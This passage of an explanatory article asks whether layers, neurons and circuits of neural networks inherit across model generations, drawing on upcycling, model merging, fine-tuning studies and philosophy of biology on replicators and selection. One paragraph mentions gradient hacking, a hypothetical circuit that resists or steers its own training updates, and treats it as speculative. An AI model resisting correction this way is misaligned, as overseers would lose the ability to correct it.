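# Heredity of neural network components across model generations

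## What are the parts of a neural network, and what does natural selection require?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training. Training a large model is so expensive that developers usually copy existing models, combine them, or train new ones to imitate them. Researchers describe the resulting models in terms of heredity, with parents, siblings and family trees, but they almost always apply these terms to whole models. It is less clear whether the terms also fit parts of a model. A single layer might have its own ancestors and descendants, and if it does, something like natural selection might favour some layers over others.

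In 2024, Meta released Llama 3 8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, and two papers that year reused its layers in different ways. *Llama 3 Meets MoE* (Vavre, He and colleagues, 2024) copied a subset of its feed-forward layers eight times each to start a larger model. *Aloe* (Gururajan, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B further on mostly medical material and merged the result with two other fine-tuned versions of it. The merging method, DARE-TIES, discards a random share of each version's changes to the original weights, then combines those of the remaining changes that agree in direction. A layer that Meta trained once can therefore have eight copies in one model, which later training made different from one another, and also contribute to a merged layer in another model. This raises the question of whether the copies and the merged layer are descendants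 of the original.

### Weights, layers and circuits

Llama 3 8B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that each list passes through 32 layers in sequence. Each of these contains two smaller layers. The first, the attention layer, moves information between tokens. Its 32 attention heads work in parallel, and each has its own weights, which determine how strongly each earlier token affects the current one and what information it contributes. The second, the feed-forward layer, transforms each token's list separately.

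Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, give the formula for feed-forward layers of this type. With simpler letters than theirs, it is

y = D (Ux ⊙ a(Gx))

where x is the incoming list. The matrices U and G each expand it to 14,336 numbers, a is a fixed non-linear function, ⊙ multiplies the two expanded lists entry by entry, and D shrinks the product back to 4,096 numbers. A neuron, on their definition, is one row of U, the matching row of G and the matching column of D. Written out by neurons, the formula becomes a sum:

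y = Σᵢ (uᵢ·x) a(gᵢ·x) dᵢ

Each neuron adds its own column dᵢ to the output, in an amount that depends on the input. One neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, and the whole layer has about 176 million. The 32 feed-forward layers together hold about 70 per cent of the model's weights. Because the order of terms in a sum makes no difference, shuffling the neurons in a layer would not change its output.

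Circuits, unlike layers, heads and neurons, have no boundaries that a programmer can point to in a file. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features (neurons, or combinations of neurons, that respond to something identifiable) and the weights that connect them. Its best-known example comes from an image-recognition network in which certain neurons respond to curved edges at a particular angle. These curve detectors draw on simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. When the researchers set the weights by hand to match their account of the circuit, the artificial version behaved much like the original. The same network also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. A circuit can run through several layers, which complicates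 questions of heredity because copying one layer out of a model may copy only part of a circuit.

Training changes all these parts by gradient descent. The developer runs the network on examples, sums up its error in one number, the loss L, and calculates for every weight w how L would change if w rose slightly. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

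where η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats many thousands of times. Every weight moves at once, in response to an error that belongs to the network as a whole, and the new value overwrites the old one. Gradient descent by itself makes no copies, and it leaves no rival versions of a part side by side to compete.

Models can be copied through checkpoints, files that record all of a model's weights at some moment of training. Anyone who has a checkpoint can duplicate it without error, load all of it, or extract a single matrix.

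### How new models draw on old ones

A new model can inherit from an earlier one by four main routes. In continued training, most commonly fine-tuning, a developer loads a checkpoint and resumes gradient descent on new data. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, and the student doesn't need to receive any of the teacher's weights. Model merging combines the weights of two or more models of similar design into one. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) notes that the merged model is the same size as each of the originals. Upcycling turns an ordinary "dense" model into a mixture of experts. It replaces a feed-forward layer with several parallel copies, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to a few of them.

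The basic method of upcycling dates to *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), and its appeal is that it saves compute. Vavre and colleagues used about 11,000 GPU hours on their eight-expert model, compared with an estimated 1.6 million to train the same design from scratch on Llama 3's full data. Developers also use the routes in sequence. Rio 3.5 Open, a model that *ACLArena* (2026) describes, began as a merge of two existing models, and its developers then distilled a stronger teacher into it. Technical writing has also adopted terms of descent, such as "ancestral dense model" and parameter inheritance in *Marco-MoE* (2026). That paper's method slices each feed-forward layer into narrower pieces before turning them into experts, so the copied unit is smaller than a layer.

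Descent is easy to document for whole models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, assembled family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Related models resembled one another more than random pairs did, although fine-tuned siblings were more alike, on average, than parent and child. But the comparison used descriptive text (licences, languages, tasks and other labels) as the models' "DNA", rather than their weights. The trees show which model came from which, but not what happened to any particular layer.

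### Lewontin's three conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the most widely cited statement of what natural selection requires. A population evolves by natural selection when its members vary, when different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and when those differences are heritable, so that parents and offspring are correlated. Lewontin's simplest illustration is two strains of bacteria that don't compete for food because they have more broth than they can use. Suppose one strain divides every day and the other every two days. If they start in equal numbers, after four days there are sixteen of the fast strain for every four of the slow, and the fast strain's share has risen from 50 to 80 per cent.

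Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, uses a case much like this one to show that counting offspring is not enough. Every individual here leaves exactly two offspring, but the fast ones do so sooner. He also thinks Lewontin's original version of the conditions is too strict because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops making any difference to reproduction. Heredity requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others in the population, not the faithful copying that Richard Dawkins ascribes to "replicators" such as genes.

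The conditions for natural selection are not limited to organisms. Lewontin applied them to molecules, citing experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which RNA multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes; without the chemical, both took one minute. The faster type took over even though the RNA needed the experimenters to supply the enzyme and raw materials. So a neural network layer's inability to copy itself does not, on its own, rule out selection among layers. The involvement of engineers does not rule it out either, since Godfrey-Smith treats the line between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for this purpose. Gradient descent produces directed rather than random variation, which Godfrey-Smith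 also allows, though selection may then explain less of the outcome.

### A part that spreads at the expense of the whole

Many pieces of DNA are selfish genetic elements, which Presgraves (2026) defines as sequences that gain an advantage in transmission while giving the organisms that carry them no benefit, or even harming them. These sequences can spread without helping the organism or lying next to DNA that does, which would be impossible if selection acted only on whole organisms.

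The P element, a short stretch of DNA in fruit flies, is a well-documented case. It encodes an enzyme that cuts the element out of one place in the genome and inserts it in another. When the cell repairs the gap using an intact copy as a template, the genome gains an extra copy of the element. *Mechanism and regulation of P element transposition* recounts how geneticists came across it in the mid-1970s, when they mated wild males of *Drosophila melanogaster* with females from strains kept in laboratories since the early 1900s. The offspring had high mutation rates, and many were sterile. The reverse cross produced healthy flies, because wild females pass on a means of repressing the element. Laboratory strains founded before the 1950s lacked the P element, but every natural population had it by the late 1970s, according to *Genomic analysis of P elements in natural populations of Drosophila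 melanogaster*. It had entered from another species and spread worldwide within decades, despite the sterility it caused. It has since invaded a sister species in much the same way, according to *Hybrid Dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans Associated with a Rapid Invasion* (Hill, Schlötterer and Betancourt, 2016).

A biologist who looked only at the fitness of whole flies would have predicted the wrong outcome. But the element's success depended on access to new hosts. According to the review *Selfish genetic elements*, sex matters so much here because in an asexual line a harmful element stays with the descendants of one individual, and lines without it tend to outcompete those that carry it.

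The idea appeals to people who worry that an AI system could contain parts with conflicting goals. Training adjusts a model according to the performance of the whole, and the P element is a warning that a process which rewards wholes can leave room for a part that works against them. Some writers on AI safety have asked whether a circuit could resist or steer the updates that gradient descent applies to it, a hypothetical behaviour called gradient hacking. They compare it to meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than half of an organism's eggs or sperm. The comparison is speculative, and it overlooks the fact that the P element multiplied and spread to new flies, while a circuit that resists change only stays where it was.

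### Persistence, lineage and selection

A part persists when it remains recognisably the same while the model around it changes. Developers sometimes guarantee this by freezing weights. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) adapts a model to a new subject by training only the router and one expert in each upcycled layer. All the other weights are frozen, so the attention heads stay exactly the same, but the training makes no new copies of them.

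Differences in persistence alone may not be enough for evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he is inclined to call this only a component of evolution by natural selection. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, accept that differences in persistence can produce a weak form of selection. They hold that the "paradigmatic" form, which builds complex adaptations step by step, requires reproduction with parent-offspring lines. Mathieu Charbonneau and François Papale disagree, arguing that a population needs only to replenish itself and retain past changes in its make-up, however it does so. Zhang and Li confine their answer to biology and leave cultural evolution open, so it does not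 automatically settle the question for neural networks.

A part has a lineage when a chain of copying or reproduction connects it to earlier parts. The eight experts that Vavre and colleagues copied from each chosen Llama layer clearly have one. Resemblance is sometimes good evidence of lineage, but it does not establish it. Mistral AI has not disclosed how it trained Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture of experts with the same layer dimensions as its earlier dense model, Mistral 7B. Lo and colleagues measured the similarity of the weights on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Mixtral's experts mostly scored 0.2 to 0.4 against one another and about 0.6 against the Mistral 7B layer. Within each of two models trained from scratch, the experts scored close to zero against one another. Mixtral's scores fit common descent rather well, because if every expert started as the Mistral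 layer and then changed in an independent direction, a similarity of 0.6 to the parent would imply about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between siblings. Mixtral's experts also keep their neurons in largely the same order, which would not be expected if the layers had been trained separately.

Natural selection on a part requires more than a lineage. The part's copy number, meaning how many copies of it exist across a population of models, has to change because of the part's own effects on its transmission, and not only because its host models did well. When developers produced 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1, the copy number of every layer rose by about the same amount, whether or not the layer was useful. The eight Llama experts don't meet the requirement either. They began as identical copies, so there was at first no variation among them to select, and the recipe copied each chosen layer eight times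 regardless of what that layer contributed. A layer would meet the requirement if engineers compared it with rival layers from other models, found that it improved every model they put it in, and therefore copied it more often than the others.

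## When is one thing a copy or descendant of another?

Suppose an engineer copies the 176 million weights of one feed-forward layer from the checkpoint of Llama 3 8B into another model's file. At two bytes per weight, the layer takes up about 350 megabytes. One drive reads the stored values, electrical signals carry them through the computer, and another drive sets its memory cells to match. The original stays where it was. The copy is usually exact, although engineers sometimes round the numbers to save space. No physical part of the old layer ends up in the new one, and the engineer and the computer do all the copying.

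The new layer is obviously a copy in the everyday sense. It is harder to say whether it is also an offspring in the sense evolution requires, because philosophers of biology disagree about what makes something an offspring. They have mostly argued about genes, cells and viruses, but some of their test cases, such as photocopies, closely resemble this one.

### Replicators and interactors

Richard Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because he wanted a more general term than "gene". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives his later definition as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The copied layer clearly meets this definition. Dawkins adds that replicators have longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. By longevity he means the survival of a line of copies, since a single DNA molecule doesn't last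 very long and loses half its material when a cell replicates it. Similarly, the layer's line would survive if Meta deleted the file in which the layer first appeared.

Dawkins chose genes over organisms as replicators because sexual reproduction breaks up an organism's combination of genes in every generation, so only fairly short stretches of DNA last long enough, as copies, for selection to act on them repeatedly. The length of a replicator therefore depends on how often reproduction breaks up the DNA. If chromosomes never exchanged material, each whole chromosome would be a replicator, and in a species without sex the whole genome would be one. By the same reasoning, if developers only copied complete checkpoints, the complete set of weights would be the replicator, and calling a single layer a replicator would add nothing. Individual layers become replicators to the extent that developers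 take models apart and reuse the layers separately.

Critics such as Stephen Jay Gould replied that natural selection acts only on whole organisms, never on a gene by itself. According to *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000), David Hull cleared up much of this dispute by separating two roles. Hull's replicator is "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". His interactor is an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to leave more copies than others. When dark moths replace pale ones in polluted woodland, genes are the replicators and moths are the interactors. In the case of Llama 3, the copied layer is a replicator and the whole model is normally the interactor, because people test, rank and download models rather than layers.

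One thing can play both roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists transposons, mobile DNA that includes the P element, among the cases where only the genes' own traits matter. Godfrey-Smith regards most talk about which entity ultimately "benefits" from selection as metaphor. He thinks that once biologists know what multiplied and what caused it to multiply, there is no further fact about the ultimate beneficiary. If he is right, calling a layer "selfish" adds nothing to an account of how it spread.

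Hull thought that an asexual organism, such as a bacterium, could itself be a replicator. Dawkins accepted only its genome as one, partly because an organism can't generally pass on changes to its body. This argument relies on a division between genome and body that neural networks lack. Engineers copy the same weights that the network uses to compute, so if fine-tuning changes a layer, later copies will contain the change.

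Hull and Dawkins both took the idea of copying more or less for granted. Godfrey-Smith defines it. What he calls a "replicate" must be like the original in the respects that matter, and the original must have helped to produce it in a way that explains the likeness. A photocopy qualifies because, although the original page can't copy itself, the marks on it determine the marks on the copy, given the machine. The layer qualifies for the same reason. If the engineer had changed one weight beforehand, the changed value would have appeared in the copy.

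The causal condition excludes many things that merely recur. Children have thumbs like their parents' thumbs, but the parent's thumb does not cause the resemblance, so Godfrey-Smith does not count thumbs as replicators. Layers of neural networks can recur in the same way. Every model trained from scratch to the Llama 3 8B design has a sixteenth layer, because the design specifies 32 layers. But each training run starts from fresh random weights, so the sixteenth layer of one such model is not a replicate of another's, even though the two correspond in position and perhaps in function.

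Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison proposed a stricter rule, under which replicators must be produced by a mechanism whose function is copying. File-copying software would easily satisfy this rule. Godfrey-Smith rejects it because evolutionary theory has to explain how specialised copying machinery arose, presumably from processes that copied things haphazardly. His looser definition leaves open whether a training procedure might copy parts even though nobody designed it to.

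### Does an offspring have to contain part of its parent?

In *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, James Griesemer (2000) bases evolution on genealogy rather than similarity, and argues that the flow of matter from parent to offspring creates genealogy. His central term is the "reproducer", an entity that multiplies with material overlap, meaning that some parts of the offspring were once parts of the parent. Those parts must also include mechanisms that enable the offspring to develop, which Griesemer defines minimally as acquiring the capacity to reproduce. A dividing cell meets both conditions. Cutting a loaf of bread in half produces material overlap, but the halves have no mechanism for making more bread.

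Griesemer illustrates the difference between copying and overlap with a painting. A photocopy may look much like the original but contains none of its material. If the canvas is torn in half, each half looks less like the original but is made entirely of its material. The copied layer is like the photocopy, so Griesemer would not count it as an offspring.

Development is a less clear obstacle. Griesemer allows for "null development", in which an entity is ready to reproduce as soon as it exists, and suggests self-sustaining chemical cycles as a candidate. A weight file can also be copied as soon as it exists. But the capacity to make the copy lies with the computer and its user, whereas each chemical in such a cycle helps to regenerate the others.

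Griesemer cares about overlap because a parent that packs organised material into its offspring makes the result less dependent on outside conditions. A photocopier, by contrast, has to hold the entire pattern of a page on its drum before rebuilding it on new paper, and it needs maintenance staff and a supply of parts. Weights depend on their surroundings in a similar way. The Llama layer works only with software that implements its design and in a host that represents tokens as lists of 4,096 numbers. Even then, a given position in the list may stand for something quite different in a separately trained host, so a perfect copy of the layer could still be useless there.

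Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, objects that requiring material overlap between parent and offspring would exclude things that clearly evolve. His main example is retroviruses, such as HIV, whose genetic material is RNA. An infected cell acquires a DNA version of the viral sequence, then later transcribes this DNA back into RNA and makes the proteins for new viral coats. Small variations pass reliably from one virus to the next, but apart from accidental recycling, no part of the new virus was ever part of the old one. He calls this "formal reproduction", in which the parent determines the form of the offspring without supplying its matter.

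LINE transposons, which are common in human DNA, reproduce in two ways. When a cell divides, it replicates them along with the rest of its DNA, and each new double strand keeps half of the old material. A LINE can also make copies of itself elsewhere in the genome. The cell copies the element into RNA and uses that RNA to make proteins, which attach to it. The proteins carry the RNA back into the nucleus, cut a chromosome and copy its sequence into DNA at the cut. The original element stays in place, and none of its material goes into the new one. The same sequence is passed on in both cases, so it would be odd to count the new elements as descendants in only one of them.

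His third example, the prion, is more doubtful. A prion is a misfolded protein that causes other proteins of the same kind to misfold. It is responsible for the other protein's shape, but not for its existence or its amino acid sequence. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks that prions may transform existing things rather than reproduce. The same doubt applies to computer files. The memory cells in the second drive existed before the engineer copied the layer, and copying changed only their state. But the original layer determines all 176 million values in the copy, while a prion passes on a single feature, so the case for reproduction is much stronger for the layer, provided that the new individual is the pattern of weights and not the hardware that stores it.

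Griesemer replied with a closer look at HIV in a chapter of *Developing Scaffolds in Evolution, Culture, and Cognition*. While an enzyme builds DNA along the viral RNA, the two strands form a hybrid molecule, made of RNA from the infecting virus and DNA that will remain in the next stage. Griesemer treats such hybrids as individuals in their own right, which transfer developmental capacities to later stages through shared parts. The parent virus and its offspring may share no matter, but a series of overlapping intermediates can connect them.

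This is a reasonable answer to the objection that HIV reproduces without any overlap. It also relaxes the original requirement from overlap between parent and offspring to overlap between neighbouring stages. The copied layer would not meet even the relaxed requirement, because the transfer never produces an object made partly of the old layer and partly of the new one, as happens when RNA and DNA lie side by side.

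The disagreement matters less for selection than it might appear. Griesemer accepts that things without material overlap can undergo non-biological cultural evolution if they vary and differ in fitness. He expects the dynamics to differ, as they do between sending a message over the Internet and posting a floppy disk. So he would deny that the layer reproduces in the biological sense, but he would not rule out selection on it. Godfrey-Smith agrees that material overlap is an important feature of many kinds of reproduction, and that formal reproduction depends on other things that reproduce in the ordinary way. Viruses depend on cells in this way, and copied layers depend on people and computers.

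### Reproduction with outside machinery

Genes also depend on machinery that they don't contain. *Individuals*, a textbook chapter by Godfrey-Smith, therefore divides reproduction into three forms. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, have their own reproductive machinery, although they still need suitable conditions. Collective reproducers, such as animals, are made of smaller things that can also reproduce. Scaffolded reproducers, such as genes and viruses, rely on outside machinery. A copied layer is also a scaffolded reproducer, but an extreme case, because its weights contain no instructions for copying files. The P element, by contrast, encodes the enzyme that moves it, and a virus induces a cell to make its coat.

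Some philosophers consider this dependence more important. In 2025, Pierrick Bourrat distinguished "reproducees", which are objects that something reproduces, from "reproducers", which have some autonomy in reproducing. He reserves the term "Darwinian individual" for reproducers with a high degree of causal control over their own reproduction. The layer is a reproducee under this scheme. Bourrat thinks the distinction gives some support to Griesemer's demand for material overlap.

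Godfrey-Smith uses "Darwinian individual" much more broadly than Bourrat does, for anything that takes part in evolution by natural selection, including genes and chromosomes. His test in *Individuals* closely follows Lewontin's three conditions, and he applies it even to artifacts and ideas. A layer could therefore be a Darwinian individual for Godfrey-Smith and only a reproducee for Bourrat, even if they agree on everything that happened to it. Bourrat's terms help describe who or what controls the copying, while Godfrey-Smith's are more useful for asking whether selection is possible.

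Developmental systems theorists would go further and question why the weights should be singled out at all. In biology, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray argue that the entire life cycle replicates, with genes as one resource among many. By analogy, what reappears when a company builds a new model is the whole process, including the data, software, chips and engineers. Godfrey-Smith answers that Griffiths and Gray are right about how a complex organism comes to exist again in each generation, which takes the whole system, but that replicators explain something narrower, how differences pass from parents to offspring. The same distinction applies to models. Producing any working model takes chips and engineers, but if two otherwise identical models behave differently because they received different versions of a layer, the copied weights explain the difference.

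In 1977, the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended asexually from one fertilised egg are, for evolutionary purposes, a single scattered plant. By this logic, every identical copy of the Llama layer would be part of one large layer spread across thousands of computers, and copying it would be growth rather than reproduction. Godfrey-Smith points out that bacteria would then not reproduce when they divide, unless they mutated substantially in the process, even though they clearly evolve. Reproduction in his sense produces distinct, countable things, whether or not they are identical. It requires that we know "who came from who" and roughly where one individual ends and another begins.

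A layer has clear enough boundaries for its copies to be counted, but a circuit often doesn't. The count also depends on what belongs to the population. If every file is a member, a million unaltered downloads of Llama 3 add a million copies of each layer, but if only distinct models are members, the downloads add none. Counting distinct models is better suited to comparing generations, because it separates the reuse of a layer in new models from the popularity of an old model. Overwriting a file doesn't add to the count in either case. *Individuals* similarly distinguishes reproduction from metamorphosis, in which a caterpillar can become only one butterfly. Replacement alone doesn't allow an individual to leave several successors.

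### Inheriting a structure and inheriting a function

When an engineer copies a layer, the new model inherits a structure: a particular arrangement of weights. It may also inherit a function, meaning the job that those weights do in the model. The two can come apart, and the formula for a feed-forward layer shows how easily. Doubling every weight in a neuron's uᵢ and halving every weight in its dᵢ leaves what the neuron adds to the output exactly as it was:

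(2uᵢ·x) a(gᵢ·x) (dᵢ/2) = (uᵢ·x) a(gᵢ·x) dᵢ

Rescaling each of the 14,336 neurons by a different amount and shuffling their order can leave what the layer does unchanged, so two layers can perform the same function with weights that look very different. Conversely, an exact copy of a layer placed in an unsuitable model no longer serves its original role, because its inputs don't mean what they did in the original model.

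In biology, a pattern can pass through unlike materials on its way to the next generation. When a young bird hears an adult's song, the sound changes its brain. Later it sings, and another young bird learns from the sound. Godfrey-Smith thinks such songs are good candidates for replicators. The sound and the brain structures don't resemble each other, but each song causes the next one to resemble it, and a change in either the sound or the brain can pass to the next bird.

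He also imagines an organism that uses its parents' DNA to make proteins, destroys the DNA, and at the end of its life works backwards from the proteins to make new DNA for its offspring. No known organism does this, but the new DNA would still be a replicate of the old. A network's function could in principle pass to new weights in a similar way, if the earlier network's outputs guided the later one's training. The new weights might look nothing like the old ones but do the same job because the old ones did it.

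But indirect routes make it harder to identify the parent. Godfrey-Smith argues that the more factors help produce a new thing, the less any one earlier thing is responsible for the resemblance. In the extreme case, we can say only that the whole causal network somehow transmits variation. He suspects that much of human culture is like this, and that real cultural replicators may be rare. If a new model learns arithmetic from an old model's answers, the old model is a plausible parent of the skill. That doesn't mean the new model has a layer descended from the one that did the arithmetic in the old model. All the old model's layers contributed to the answers, and training may have distributed the arithmetic differently across the new model's layers.

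Some philosophers conclude that heredity doesn't require lines of descent. Hazelwood (2025), in *Beanbag Holobionts*, contrasts two positions on whether a holobiont, which is a host together with its microbes, can be an evolutionary individual. One gives priority to the "stability of lineages" and the other to the "stability of traits", and Hazelwood attributes the conflict to different accounts of natural selection. Under the second position, a trait is hereditary when variants of it keep reappearing across generations, even if no continuous line of ancestors connects the things that have it.

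The standard example is a small squid that glows with the help of *Vibrio* bacteria. A young squid collects its bacteria from seawater, not from its parents, so there are lines of descent from squid to squid and from bacterium to bacterium, but not from one squid-and-bacteria pair to another. Those who think heredity requires a lineage will say that the pair has no heredity of its own. Defenders of trait stability say that it does if pairs differ in how they glow and the differences persist over generations. To keep the idea from applying to everything, they require both that the trait has variants and that something actively maintains it. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) discusses the related proposal that natural selection doesn't require reproduction that forms lineages.

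This position can account for the copied layer, since copying is one way to keep a trait stable. But it also covers cases in which nobody copies any weights. Suppose a company trains every new model from scratch on much the same data, and each one ends up with the same unusual style of reasoning. If other companies' models had different styles, and these differences persisted, one could argue that the style was hereditary. But the whole model, or the company's way of producing models, would have inherited it, and no layer would have an ancestor. Trait stability is therefore a serious account of how functions persist, but it can't settle whether parts of networks have lineages, because it excludes that question by design.

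### Four tests for a part

Taken together, these accounts suggest four tests for whether a part of a network has a line of descent on which selection might act:

1. Descent: the later part exists because of the earlier one.
2. Resemblance: the later part resembles the earlier one because of that descent.
3. Inherited variation: when there are different versions of the part, their differences pass to their descendants.
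4. Separate copy number: the number of copies of the part can change by a different proportion from the number of host models.

The tests for descent, resemblance and inherited variation state what Lewontin's condition of heredity would mean for a part. The copy-number test checks whether a part could differ from its hosts in reproductive success. None of the tests requires material overlap, because retroviruses evolve by passing on form rather than material, and even Griesemer's defence of overlap leaves room for evolution without it. Nor do they require reproductive autonomy, since genes have very little.

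Descent and resemblance need separate tests because each can occur without the other. In some species, parents and offspring look nothing alike. A fern's spores grow into small, flat, often heart-shaped plants, which in turn produce ferns. A layer might likewise begin as a copy of another and then change so much in training that no trace of the original weights remains. Conversely, the sixteenth layers of two separately trained models might be alike without sharing an ancestor.

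Checking for inherited variation requires at least two versions of a part. Godfrey-Smith calls a structure with several transmissible states a "replicator variable" and the states themselves "replicator variants". For example, the sixteenth feed-forward layer could be a variable, with Meta's original weights and a medically fine-tuned set as two variants. Exact copying preserves every difference between them. If training then alters the copies, the test is whether the medical version's descendants remain closer to it than the original's descendants are.

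The range of possible variants matters too. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish replicators that can pass on only a few states from those that can pass on an indefinitely large number, and argue that evolution can't keep producing novelty without the second kind. A layer with 176 million adjustable numbers has far more possible states than selection could ever explore. Most of those states would be useless, as would most random DNA sequences.

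Copied layers fail the test of separate copy number more often than any other. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in our cells, pass it. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and Godfrey-Smith notes that they still reproduce on a partly independent schedule. A cell normally replicates its nuclear DNA once per division, while its mitochondria constantly multiply and die, so their number varies. Most layers are more like nuclear DNA because each new model adds one copy, as with the derivatives of Granite 3.1. But when Vavre and colleagues made eight experts from a single Llama layer, the number of copies per host rose from one to eight. Moving a layer into an unrelated model also separates the layer's copy number from that of its old model, because the layer gains a host and the rest of the old model does not.

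## What happens to a part when training continues from earlier weights?

When developers continue training from a checkpoint, each layer, head and neuron of the new model begins as an exact copy of the part in the same position in the old one. Training then changes the copies, so how much of each part survives has to be measured.

Developers usually call further training continued pretraining when the new data is a large body of text, and fine-tuning when it is a smaller set aimed at particular behaviour, such as answering questions in a chat. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. The old part remains, with a correction added. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*,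 used LoRA to teach multiplication and division to Pythia-1.4B, a small language model. The trained matrices had only 0.44 per cent as many weights as the model, but they raised its accuracy from 40 to 94 per cent. A small change to the weights can therefore change behaviour a lot, and a part that looks almost the same after training may be doing something new.

### Growing a network without changing its function

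A checkpoint normally fits only a model of the same shape. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) overcame this limit by enlarging a trained network without changing the function it computes, then resuming training.

Suppose a neuron receives two inputs through weights of 3 and 1, and passes its value to the output through a weight of 4. If the inputs are 1 and 2, the neuron's value is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and it contributes 4 × 5 = 20 to the output. To split it, the developer adds a second neuron with the same incoming weights, so that it also has a value of 5, and gives each neuron an outgoing weight of 2, half the original. The pair contributes 2 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 20, and the split leaves the output unchanged for any other inputs too. To split a neuron into k copies, the developer divides the outgoing weight by k. The same method works on the neurons in Llama's feed-forward layers, where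 the developer copies uᵢ and gᵢ and gives each copy half of dᵢ.

Exact copies would be useless because gradient descent would update them in the same way and they would never differ. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the copies, unless the training method already includes randomness that separates them.

One way to make a network deeper is to insert a layer that at first passes on its input unchanged. According to *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024), this works only with activation functions that have no further effect when applied a second time. The common function that turns negative numbers into zero is one of these. The inserted layer has no ancestor in the old network, because its starting weights would be the same whatever that network had learned. Splitting a neuron instead produces two descendants that together do what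 the original neuron did.

Chen and colleagues tested widening on an image-recognition network that had about 30 per cent of the standard number of weights in most layers. After they expanded it to standard size, it reached the same final accuracy as a network trained from scratch, but sooner.

### Inherited layers in evolved image classifiers

Two years later, Real, Moore and colleagues at Google (2017) used inherited weights in artificial evolution. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, they kept a population of 1,000 networks that sorted small photographs into ten categories. A computer repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one and copied the other. It then made one random change to the copy, such as adding a layer or altering the size of a filter, trained it for 25,600 steps and added it to the population.

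Because 25,600 steps were too few to train a large network fully, each child kept its parent's weights in every layer whose shape had not changed. Changing a layer's filter size discarded only that layer's weights, and changing the learning rate discarded none. A layer could therefore have a much shorter line of descent than the network containing it. For example, a network whose ancestry went back to the start of the experiment might contain a layer that had started from random weights one generation earlier.

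Five runs with inheritance reached an average accuracy of 94.1 per cent. A single run without it reached 92.2 per cent in the same time, and a run in which the computer copied and deleted networks at random reached 87.3 per cent. Real and colleagues also tried combining the trained weights of two parents, but this did not help.

Prellberg and Kramer (2018), in *Lamarckian Evolution of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the benefit more carefully by repeating each experiment 20 times. On the same photographs, networks with inherited weights averaged 85 per cent after a total of 128 passes through the training data, while networks without them averaged 82 per cent after 512 passes. The method is called "Lamarckian" because offspring inherit what their parents acquired in training. Changing the number of filters in one layer changes the shape of the next layer's input, so the next layer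 may lose its inherited weights as well.

Some evolutionary methods keep an explicit pedigree for parts. Lyu, ElSaid and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Weight Initialization and Weight Inheritance Effects on Neuroevolution*, evolved networks that predict readings from a power plant and wind turbines. Their software gives every component an "innovation number" when it first appears, an idea from a 2002 method called NEAT, and descendants of the component keep the number. If both parents have a component with the same number, the child's weight is

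w = w₁ + r(w₂ − w₁)

where w₁ comes from the fitter parent and r is a random number between −0.5 and 1.5. If the parents' weights are 2 and 4, an r of 0.25 gives 2.5 and an r of −0.5 gives 1, outside the range between them. If only one parent has the component, the child gets a plain copy. Two components with the same number may have very different weights, because the number records descent and says nothing about resemblance.

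### A circuit that survives fine-tuning

Language models have no innovation numbers, but after ordinary fine-tuning a part's position identifies its ancestor, so researchers can compare what the two do. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of objects in a text by comparing Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, with three fine-tuned versions. Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ended with a phrase to complete, such as "Box F contains the". Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on this task from 66 to 82 per cent.

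Researchers found the circuit in Llama-7B by replacing the signals between particular heads with signals from a scrambled prompt and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. The resulting circuit has 72 attention heads. Some locate the correct object's position in the list, others pass that position along, and a final group retrieves the object at that position.

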